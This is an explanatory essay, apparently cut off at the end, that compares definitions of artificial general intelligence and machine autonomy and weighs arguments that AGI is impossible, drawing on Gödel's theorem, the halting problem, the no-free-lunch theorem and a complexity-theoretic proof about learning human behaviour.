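# Whether artificial general intelligence and true machine autonomy are feasible, and what follows for governance if they are not

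## What do "general intelligence" and "autonomy" mean when said of a machine?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that would match people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Most of the AI that engineers have built is narrow AI, which is competent at one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or reading postcodes. For a long time, few researchers were interested in AGI. Ben Goertzel, one of those who pursued it in the 1990s, recalls that anyone who spoke of building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase" (Musser, 2026, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*).

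By September 2026, some of the most powerful people in the AI industry were saying that AGI had arrived. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but that he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Within days, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and, according to Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*, credited Nvidia's hardware. It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

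Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, December 2025) that AGI is an unscientific myth. He says its believers imagine a machine of limitless generality, read human motives into software, and assume that enough intelligence would bring unlimited power over the physical world. Judging between him and Huang is easier if we know what each means by AGI, but the people announcing it have done little to define it. Brockman called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks that Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) takes from the trade site The New Stack. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly dismissed AGI as "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained, in Business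 Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition.

### Five definitions

OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of purpose, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* separates this into two requirements: the system has to be capable across many kinds of work, and it has to do the work without a person directing every action. Software that could take over most bookkeeping, programming, legal drafting and similar work, given only a goal, would go a long way toward meeting this definition, even if it could not learn a new card game. An economic definition is attractive because payrolls and output can be counted. But the Charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers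 to jobs, hours or wages, or whether plumbing and nursing are included. What counts as economically valuable work also changes, since firms stop paying people for work that software does cheaply. The vagueness once mattered commercially because AGI was a trigger in an earlier contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, though Brockman told reporters that this was no longer so.

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grading progress towards AGI instead of setting a single threshold for it. Their "Levels of AGI" scheme, published by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues in 2023, grades systems by performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they do to that standard). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the performance thresholds. A "Competent" system performs at least at the 50th percentile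 of skilled adults, an "Expert" one at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one above everybody. "Emerging" is the grade below Competent. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, counts as Virtuoso Narrow AI, while the general-purpose systems of about 2024 reach only Emerging AGI. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) presents a version of the scheme in which the general category covers non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. On this scheme, a kind of AGI already existed in 2024, so it is more useful to ask which grade a system has reached.

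People who want a single threshold have to choose a row. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) chooses "Competent", which means roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. It argues that this label is likely to cause trouble because current models are already superhuman in many respects and lack only generality, so the first machine to qualify will far outdo people at many tasks. A much stricter definition, one of those collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires a machine to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Two people using these two definitions could agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

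Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid treats generality as binary, either narrow or general. They propose five gradations of breadth, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes as depending on the number and diversity of the tasks an agent masters. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, argues that existing tests do not cover the breadth of human cognition or offer robust comparisons with people. This is a serious gap because the grid rates performance by percentile, and "90th percentile" is meaningless without human test results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the choice of benchmarks, the certification of results and any later revision remain linked to the laboratory that wrote the scheme.

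*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results by looking for scores that rise and fall together. The abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total score, are reasoning about unfamiliar problems, mathematics, literacy, general knowledge, handling images, handling sound, speed at simple tasks, and three kinds of memory (holding things in mind for a moment, storing new information for the long term, and retrieving it later). The test items are often simple, such as the common-sense question of whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored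 57 per cent. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the capacity to go on learning from recent experience.

The paper's 33 authors include both Marcus, Huang's critic, and Yoshua Bengio, who has warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI, so people with very different expectations can at least agree on a measure. The measure deliberately excludes physical skill. It also excludes specialised economic know-how, because the paper treats human-level AI and "economy-level AI" as separate. A machine could therefore score 100 per cent and still lack the trade knowledge that most employers pay for.

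Adding up the ten scores is the weak point. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets a high score on one ability hide the complete absence of another. A machine with nine perfect abilities and no long-term memory storage scores 90 per cent, although a person who could form no new memories would struggle to hold down almost any job. The same machine scores zero under the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. Both averages are valid, and which one better measures AGI depends on whether the abilities can stand in for one another. Arithmetic cannot settle that, because it is a claim about how minds work.

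Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition with no human in it. They begin with an informal one, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. The environment $\mu$, such as a maze, a card game or a market, is represented by the probabilities of what the agent will observe and what reward it will get after each action. The set $E$ contains every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The value $V_\mu^\pi$ measures the agent's success in $\mu$ as the total reward it can expect to collect there, which lies between 0 and 1.

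$K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a random string of the same length has high complexity because, in general, no program much shorter than the string can reproduce it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives each environment a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity, so the weight is 1/1,024 at 10 bits and about a millionth at 20. The sign $\sum$ means that the weighted successes are added over every environment in $E$. The total, $\Upsilon$ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

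The weighting applies Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter illustrate the principle with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone continues it with 10, although a polynomial exists that fits all four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so in effect they test whether people apply Occam's razor.

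Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, has very low universal intelligence under this formula. Its $V$ is very high in chess but poor in nearly every other environment, and chess is complex enough to carry only a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which actions have brought reward, picks the best-looking one 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random, because that program can exploit simple regularities in any environment.

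Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can calculate $K$ in general, only approximate it. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the formula "is not straightforward". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a deeper objection. It endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection has force because the environments that matter to people, such as hospitals and elections, are not simple, and the formula gives each of them almost no weight.

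François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than by the skills it has. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test he introduced in 2019, as an attempt to measure this efficiency. Suppose two programs play a card game equally well, but one reached that level after twenty hands and the other after twenty million. A test of skill would rate them equal, while Chollet would call the quick learner more intelligent. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, applies a similar standard when he tells Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet. He argues that it would have read far less than a person and would learn and reason much better.

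The five definitions give different answers for the same machine. A large language model that can draft contracts and debug code unaided has gone some way towards meeting OpenAI's definition. On the DeepMind grid it counts as general, at a grade that depends on whom it is compared with. If it cannot store what it learned yesterday, as GPT-5 could not, it falls short of Hendrycks and colleagues' standard. The enormous amount of text it needed counts against it on Chollet's measure, and nobody can work out its exact result on Legg and Hutter's. Scores on a single test can also depend on how the test is run. Business Standard reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a recent version of ARC when the testers cleared its reasoning between moves and 99.9 per cent when they let it keep that reasoning. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, because they could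 already do things for which nobody had directly trained them. Some of the disagreement between Brockman and Mueller is therefore about what the term means, though they may also disagree about machines.

### Is there one scale at all?

All five definitions rank machines in some way, and some scholars think the ranking itself is a mistake. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has long objected to the idea that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, so that each success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. Oldenburg and colleagues trace such disputes to two conceptions of intelligence that researchers often leave unstated.

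Intelligence realists believe that a single universal capacity underlies all intelligent behaviour, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Legg and Hutter's formula is the clearest example, since it adds up success in every environment on a common scale. Pluralists deny each of these claims. They think intelligence is a collection of different capacities, each bound to the setting in which it developed, and that ranking systems across settings is impossible or meaningless. When larger models do better on many tests at once, realists see convergence on general intelligence, while pluralists see improvement on those tests. Oldenburg and colleagues treat the two positions as ends of a spectrum, with many researchers in between.

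Pluralists use the desert ant as a test case. It finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping a running record of the distance and direction it has travelled, a method that would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks work better. Pluralists conclude that no navigator is best everywhere. Realists answer that ants and people are solving the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, with different equipment. Pluralists reply that "path planning" is a description human analysts impose from outside, and that the ant faces no such problem. But if every strategy that works in its niche counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything.

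If pluralists are right about intelligence, that would undo universal rankings and make any single "AGI score" look arbitrary. It would do much less damage to OpenAI's definition or to a long checklist of human tasks, because a machine could match people on every item on such a list even if the items had nothing in common. Pluralism is a good reason to doubt that progress on some items guarantees progress on the rest, but it is no reason to think that any item is impossible for a machine to master.

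### Generality, competence and autonomy

Much of the confusion about AGI comes from using one term for three properties. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) matches these to the letters A, G and I: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He defines full AGI as a machine that combines all three at or above the level of the most capable people. He believes such a machine is possible and that humanity should choose not to build it.

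In practice, a system can easily have one of these properties without the others. Musser observes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Considering autonomy as well gives a clearer picture of four familiar kinds of system.

| System | Generality | Competence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Very low: arithmetic only | Far above any person | None: it acts only when someone presses a key |
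| Auction bot | Very low: bidding under fixed rules | High within its auction | High within its budget: it can bid for days without approval |
| Early chatbot built on a language model | High: almost any subject one can put into words | Uneven, often below a skilled adult | Low: one answer to each prompt |
| Long-running AI agent of 2026 | High: research, programming, office software | High at many tasks, with gaps | Considerable: it takes many steps towards a goal before reporting back |

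An AI agent, in the last row, is a system that takes a series of actions through software tools or machines to reach a goal. The auction bot shows that a system needs hardly any generality to act unsupervised and spend real money. Definitions of AGI differ in how they treat autonomy. OpenAI's requires it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the DeepMind scheme grades it separately, as a matter of how people and systems interact. None of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities is autonomy, so a machine that only answered questions could score full marks on all ten and still not meet OpenAI's definition.

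"Autonomy" can mean operational autonomy or self-determination. Operational autonomy is the capacity to act for a time without human supervision, towards a goal that someone else has set. Self-determination, or "true" autonomy, is the capacity to have and revise goals of one's own. The auction bot has only operational autonomy, since it cannot conclude that its owner would be better off without the painting. Generality and competence do not by themselves give a machine self-determination. In Legg and Hutter's framework the reward comes from the environment, so even an agent with the highest possible score would be pursuing a goal it had been given. Mueller's charge that believers in AGI read human motives into software is about self-determination, whose conditions philosophers dispute. Operational autonomy does not require human motives, and software with a good deal of it is already on sale.

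### What "not feasible" can mean

The claim that AGI is not feasible is just as ambiguous, and the different readings justify very different behaviour.

Someone may mean that AGI is impossible in principle because logic, mathematics or physics rules it out, whatever methods people use. Legg and Hutter's theory contains an example of this kind of impossibility. No computer can run the agent that would get the highest possible $\Upsilon$, because doing so exactly would require values of $K$ that no program can calculate. If a similar proof existed for AGI in the ordinary sense, governments could permanently stop worrying about AGI itself. But a proof applies only to the thing it defines. The impossibility of the perfect agent doesn't tell us whether a machine could be as capable as a competent accountant, because an accountant's work doesn't require computing $K$.

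Or the claim may be that AGI is infeasible in practice, meaning that it is possible in principle but needs more data, computing power, money or knowledge than people will have. Perfect chess by exhaustive search is infeasible in this sense. The game is finite, so a program could in theory examine every line of play, but no computer that anyone expects to build could finish. An argument of this type depends on estimates of the resources needed, which change. It supports giving AGI a low priority while monitoring those estimates, since a method that needed fewer resources would reopen the question.

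The most modest reading is that enlarging or refining today's kind of system will not produce AGI, though another kind might. Improving the propeller aeroplane would never have put anyone into orbit, but rockets did. Bach's complaint about models that must read the whole internet is of this type, because he describes a better machine without denying that one could exist. If he is right, investors who expect AGI from the next, larger model are likely to lose money, and forecasts that extend present trends deserve suspicion. AGI could still be close, because nobody can say when a new method will appear. A government that accepted this reading could reasonably stop planning around the next model release, but it would have no grounds for ruling out AGI.

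## Do mathematical theorems show that AGI is impossible?

People who believe a theorem rules out AGI usually appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Turing's halting problem or the no-free-lunch theorem of machine learning. In 2024, a group of cognitive scientists, computer scientists and philosophers added a proof about learning human behaviour from data. These results concern formal objects, such as axiom systems, programs and probability distributions, so each argument needs an extra premise to connect the theorem to a machine that can do what people do. Most of the dispute is about those premises. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's argument from the complexity of the brain differs because it depends on what today's mathematics can model.

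### Gödel's incompleteness theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules of inference so explicit that a computer could check every step of a proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic fails to prove some true statement of arithmetic. He coded statements about proofs as statements about whole numbers, which let him construct a sentence, G, that amounts to "this system contains no proof of G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that such a proof exists, which contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore contains no proof of G, and since this is what G states, G is true.

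The philosopher John Lucas turned this into an argument against thinking machines in 1961. The physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Its steps are roughly these:

1. Suppose that a computer could produce exactly the mathematical truths that a human mathematician can establish.
2. The computer follows fixed rules, so its output matches the theorems of some formal system, F.
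3. By Gödel's theorem, if F is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, G(F), so the computer will never produce that sentence.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
5. She can therefore establish a truth that the computer cannot, which contradicts the first step.

The argument applies whichever computer we choose. Adding G(F) as a new axiom doesn't avoid the problem, because the enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence. Penrose concluded that human understanding relies on physical processes that no computer can simulate. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that thinking could still be a computational process in some sense. Penrose denies only that thinking is equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

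The fourth step is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning shows the mathematician only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. F can prove this too, so she has no advantage yet. To conclude that G(F) is true, she has to know that F is consistent, and F is supposed to contain everything she can establish. Nobody knows that human mathematical reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction.

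She may also be unable to find her own Gödel sentence. Writing down G(F) requires a complete description of F, and if F captures her own reasoning, that description might be as long and complicated as a full map of her brain. She could be equivalent to a computer without knowing which one, as the philosopher Paul Benacerraf noted in 1967. C. H. Whiteley had made a similar point in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas is consistent, he never asserts it, so it is true, and everyone else can say so without contradiction. It would be odd to conclude from this that everyone else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

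Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are slips, which people take back when somebody points them out. Penrose relied on conclusions that mathematicians reach after careful checking and regard as beyond doubt. But if we judge people by their corrected conclusions, we should judge machines the same way. A program that guesses, makes mistakes and revises them does not produce the theorems of a consistent formal system, so Gödel's theorem does not limit what it may come up with. Alan Turing made this point to the London Mathematical Society in 1947, when he said that a machine could not be both infallible and intelligent, but that the theorems did not settle how intelligent a fallible machine might be.

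Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that computers miss one peculiar class of arithmetical sentences. A machine with that gap could still do most economically valuable work, which is all that OpenAI's definition of AGI requires. Penrose would answer that people use the same insight needed for Gödel sentences whenever they understand anything, but that is a claim about psychology, and Gödel's theorem is not evidence for it.

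Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, applies a new version of the argument to language models, legal systems and economic models. Buono claims that no coherent and sufficiently expressive system of finitely many rules can produce, without outside help, the theorem that asserts the system's own limits. The draft contains a serious error. It assumes that a computer can always determine whether a statement follows from the rules, because a computer can list all the derivations. Searching the list will eventually turn up a derivation if there is one, but if there is none, the search may go on forever, and the computer may have no way to tell that it should stop.

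### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The general form of that difficulty is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. In 1936, Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose such a program, H, existed. We could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program as its input. D uses H to find out whether that program would halt if given its own text, and then does the opposite. If H answers "halts", D loops forever, and if H answers "runs forever", D stops. Now suppose we give D its own text. H's answer is then about what D itself will do on this input, and D does the opposite. H is wrong whichever answer it gives, so H cannot exist.

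In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program ever outputs the number 7, or whether it calculates the right tax for every income. Questions about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 100 lines, remain easy.

These results show that AGI is impossible only if AGI must solve every problem of this kind. Turing did rule out a machine that gives the right answer to every well-defined problem, but nobody would call people generally intelligent by that standard either. For example, a program of about ten lines can go through the even numbers greater than 2 in order and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Anyone who could always tell whether programs halt could read those lines and settle Goldbach's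 conjecture, the claim that no such number exists, which has been open since 1742. A defender of the argument could reply that people have a power of insight that no program has, but that is Penrose's claim again, and the halting problem gives it no new support.

Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can check every program for competence, but it does not rule out competent programs. For example, no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it adds whole numbers correctly, yet a beginner can write a program that adds them correctly.

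Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, draw a more careful conclusion from the same mathematics. They note that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it follows from a fixed set of standard axioms, whereas trial division can decide whether any given number is prime if we wait long enough. They infer that open mathematical questions will remain difficult for computers for essentially the same reason that they are difficult for people. This is a reason to doubt that a machine could settle every mathematical question, but not that one could match or surpass the best mathematicians.

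Dean and Naibo support their case with three successes of automated mathematics: a theorem prover's solution of the Robbins problem in algebra, a computer search that settled a question about Pythagorean triples, and an improved bound on a problem in combinatorics, obtained with the help of a language model. They judged that each came from brute-force search and concerned a logically simple kind of statement. This part of their paper is already dated. By June 2026, *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the long-running theory of computing blog Computational Complexity, asked whether recent advances in AI-created proofs could help with the field's best-known open problem. Such advances don't affect undecidability, because a machine could prove many difficult theorems and still be unable to decide every statement.

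### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorem, which is about learning from examples. Roughly, if we average over all possible problems and count each equally, every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen. Any advantage a method has on some problems is offset by an equal disadvantage on others.

The smallest interesting case has two possible inputs, A and B. A function assigns "yes" or "no" to each, so there are four possible functions. A learner sees the value at A and must predict the value at B. The table compares a learner that predicts the same value with one that predicts the opposite.

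| Value at A | Value at B | Predicts the same value | Predicts the opposite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong |
| Yes | No | Wrong | Right |
| No | No | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | Wrong | Right |

Both learners are right for two of the four functions, and so is every other learner, including one that always predicts "yes". Once we know the value at A, two functions remain, and they disagree about B, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other.

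More evidence doesn't help. There are 1,048,576 possible yes-or-no functions on 20 inputs. After a learner has seen 19 of the values, exactly two functions still fit, one with "yes" at the last input and one with "no". If we count the two equally, the learner still has only a 50% chance of guessing the last value correctly.

This would count against AGI if the problems a machine faces were spread evenly over all possible functions. *counting arguments and ai*, a post on a personal blog, rejects that premise, arguing that the problems people want to solve are not random and tend to resemble one another, which is why a technique that works on one often works on others.

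Suppose A and B are two mushrooms of the same species, and the question is whether they are poisonous. Functions in which both are poisonous or both are safe are common, while mixed ones are rare. If the two mushrooms match 95 per cent of the time, the learner that predicts the same value is right 95 per cent of the time, and the one that predicts the opposite is right 5 per cent of the time. The theorem remains true, but it gives all the functions equal weight, and for mushrooms they are not equally likely.

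In a world that did have the even weighting, ten thousand sunrises would give no reason to expect another one tomorrow, because nearly all functions on a large number of inputs have no pattern. People couldn't learn anything in such a world either, since the theorem applies to them as much as to machines. It therefore can't show that people have an ability that machines must lack.

In machine learning, an "inductive bias" is the set of assumptions that a learning method brings to its data. The first learner in the table has a bias towards treating similar things alike. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the example of convolutional neural networks, an image-recognition design whose bias suits natural photographs. These networks look for the same small visual patterns in every part of a picture, which works because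 an edge or an eye looks much the same wherever it appears. Guerzhoy adds, following the philosopher David Hume, that the success of learning from experience is itself a contingent fact about the universe. An argument that such learning must fail at some task in our universe therefore needs evidence about our universe.

Generality still has a limit, because a learner with no assumptions learns nothing, and no set of assumptions is best for every problem. This agrees with what pluralists conclude from the desert ant. But human learners rely on particular assumptions too, and AGI needs to do well only on the kinds of problem that people do well on. Whether engineers can find assumptions that are good enough is an empirical question. Guerzhoy accepts that we may never find them, and says only that, as far as he knows, nobody has proved that we can't.

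### The proof about learning human behaviour

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) tries to prove a result about AGI itself, which Gödel, Turing and Wolpert did not. It accepts for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a program that behaves like a person could exist. It claims that finding such a program by machine learning would take an astronomical amount of time and data, whichever method the engineers used. If that is right, AGI of this kind is possible in principle but infeasible in practice.

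They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from records of human behaviour. Each record is a pair: a situation, $s$, and something that a person might do in it, $b$. She can draw as many pairs as she likes from a probability distribution, $\mathcal{D}$, which represents how people behave. The number $n$ measures how complex the situations are, as the number of bits needed to describe them. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program $A$, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, such that

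$$p_{\text{program}} \;\ge\; p_{\text{blind}} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $p_{\text{program}}$ is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly chosen situation, and $p_{\text{blind}}$ is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour blindly. In situation $s$, a blind choice succeeds with probability $|B_s|/|B|$, where $B_s$ is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation and $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, that probability is 1 per cent.

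The program has to beat blind choice by a margin, $\epsilon(n)$, which can be tiny as long as it doesn't shrink too fast as situations become more complex. A margin of $1/n^2$ is acceptable, for example. When $n$ is 100, that is one ten-thousandth, so a program that behaved like a person 1.01 per cent of the time would pass. Ingenia needs only a small probability of finding such a program, provided that this probability also doesn't shrink too fast.

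Van Rooij and colleagues also grant Ingenia data without errors or sampling bias, any learning method anyone ever invents, and a guarantee that a suitable program exists. They reason that if the problem is intractable even for her, it must be at least as hard for real engineers with messy internet data.

"Intractable" means that the resources needed grow faster than any fixed power of $n$. For example, a method that takes $n^2$ steps needs 100 steps when $n$ is 10 and 10,000 when $n$ is 100. A method that takes $2^n$ steps needs 1,024 steps when $n$ is 10 and more than $10^{30}$ when $n$ is 100. At a billion steps a second, a computer would need about 40 trillion years to perform that many.

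The proof is a reduction, which means that it turns a fast solution to one problem into a fast solution to another problem that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. We receive strings of bits, each with a yes/no label, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program below a certain size gets every label right, or no program below that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. We have to determine which. The two possibilities could hardly be further apart, but Shuichi Hirahara's work of 2022 implies that telling them apart is intractable. The reduction then goes as follows:

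1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method, M, that solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give M the labelled strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a "situation" and each label as a "behaviour".
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh strings.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If that program clearly beats chance, conclude that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, conclude that none does.

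The conclusion would almost always be correct. If a perfect program exists, each attempt by M has a fair probability of finding one that beats chance, so repeated attempts would almost certainly succeed. If no program beats chance, M cannot find one. The procedure would also be fast, which is impossible if Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that M cannot exist, a result they call the Ingenia Theorem.

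The theorem depends on an assumption about computing that most specialists believe but nobody has proved. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is "yes". Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would give us a fast method for every problem in NP. The procedure above uses random samples and occasionally errs, so the argument has to assume that fast randomised methods cannot solve every problem in NP. This assumption, written $\mathrm{NP} \not\subseteq \mathrm{BPP}$, is slightly stronger than the famous conjecture that $\mathrm{P} \ne \mathrm{NP}$, where P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly without random choices.

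Van Rooij and colleagues draw sweeping conclusions about real AI from the theorem. They say any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human under lenient tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend the claim to single abilities such as language and reasoning, because these also have to handle an unlimited range of situations. They also think engineers could not build a mind piece by piece, since a fast way to make the pieces and combine them would be a fast way to make the whole.

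### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues use the symbol $\mathcal{D}$ in two ways. When they describe Ingenia's task, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it can be any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw samples. The second step of the reduction needs the broader meaning, because it gives M data that have nothing to do with people. But a method that learns human behaviour doesn't have to work on arbitrary strings of bits. Similarly, a person's failure to break a military cipher wouldn't show that she couldn't learn Portuguese.

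Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work if AI-by-Learning means learning from any distribution. In that case, it shows that no fast method learns every pattern that a computer can efficiently produce, which computer scientists have known in general terms since the 1980s. If AI-by-Learning means learning from human behaviour, the proof is incomplete, because nobody has shown that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

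Guerzhoy shows the gap in the proof by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof uses no facts about people, so the same steps would show that learning to label the photographs is intractable. Yet Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a neural network to do it in 2012. The same steps would also "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which takes little more than adding up the brightness of the pixels.

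Guerzhoy compares the mistake to a familiar one about logic puzzles. The problem known as SAT is to determine whether any assignment of values to a set of true-or-false variables satisfies every condition on a list. SAT is NP-complete, and so presumably intractable in the worst case. But if every condition involves at most two variables, a computer can solve the puzzle quickly. A particular puzzle isn't necessarily hard just because it belongs to a family that has hard members. Human behaviour is one particular distribution with a great deal of structure. Chess players follow the rules, for instance, and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences.

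This also undermines the claim that Ingenia's task is easier than the real one. Perfect data and unlimited choice of method make her task easier, but her method must also work on every distribution, which could make the task much harder. Its difficulty therefore doesn't give a lower bound on the difficulty real engineers face.

In reply, one could try to show that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary, because people can carry out algorithms such as encryption with pen and paper, and encrypted text looks like noise to anyone without the key. Guerzhoy doubts that this helps. If the records include the person's working, the task may become easy. If they leave out both the working and a secret key, the task is impossible but uninteresting, since no human onlooker could predict the result either. An AGI would have to be able to encrypt a message when given the key, which ordinary software already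 does.

Van Rooij has pointed out that the proof allows only distributions from which a computer can sample quickly, not completely arbitrary ones. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes far too little, since a computer can just as quickly produce endless strings that no person would ever utter. He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original proof, has since accepted his paper.

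A more general limitation of complexity theory is that a proof of NP-hardness doesn't show at what size a problem becomes unmanageable, or how often the hard cases occur. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that the theory's results mainly describe how fully general solutions behave in the limit, and have no practical bearing on what AI or people can do. That goes too far, because modern cryptography relies on problems staying hard in practice. According to *Computational Complexity*, AI and other advances have given people most of the benefits they would expect if P equalled NP, while their cryptographic codes remain secure.

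Evolution poses another difficulty for the view that no physical process can tractably produce human-level intelligence. Guerzhoy observes that a physical process on Earth has already produced creatures with human-level language. If no physical process could do that tractably, then either our beliefs about P and NP are wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly answer that evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour and had a whole planet and billions of years to work with. The example makes it hard to believe that no method can produce human-level minds, but it doesn't show that engineers can do so within a century.

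A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour precise enough to reason about, and cognitive science is nowhere near having one. It would also have to account for the difference between behaving like a person and being as capable as one. AI-by-Learning tests whether a program does what a human might do, but a machine that solved an engineering problem in a way no human would think of could still count as AGI under most definitions. In his 2026 survey of sceptical arguments, Guerzhoy finds that even those that can be stated precisely are far from being provable. He thinks that if a system with human-level language ever exists, people will see it working before anyone proves it was possible.

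### What the theorems do rule out

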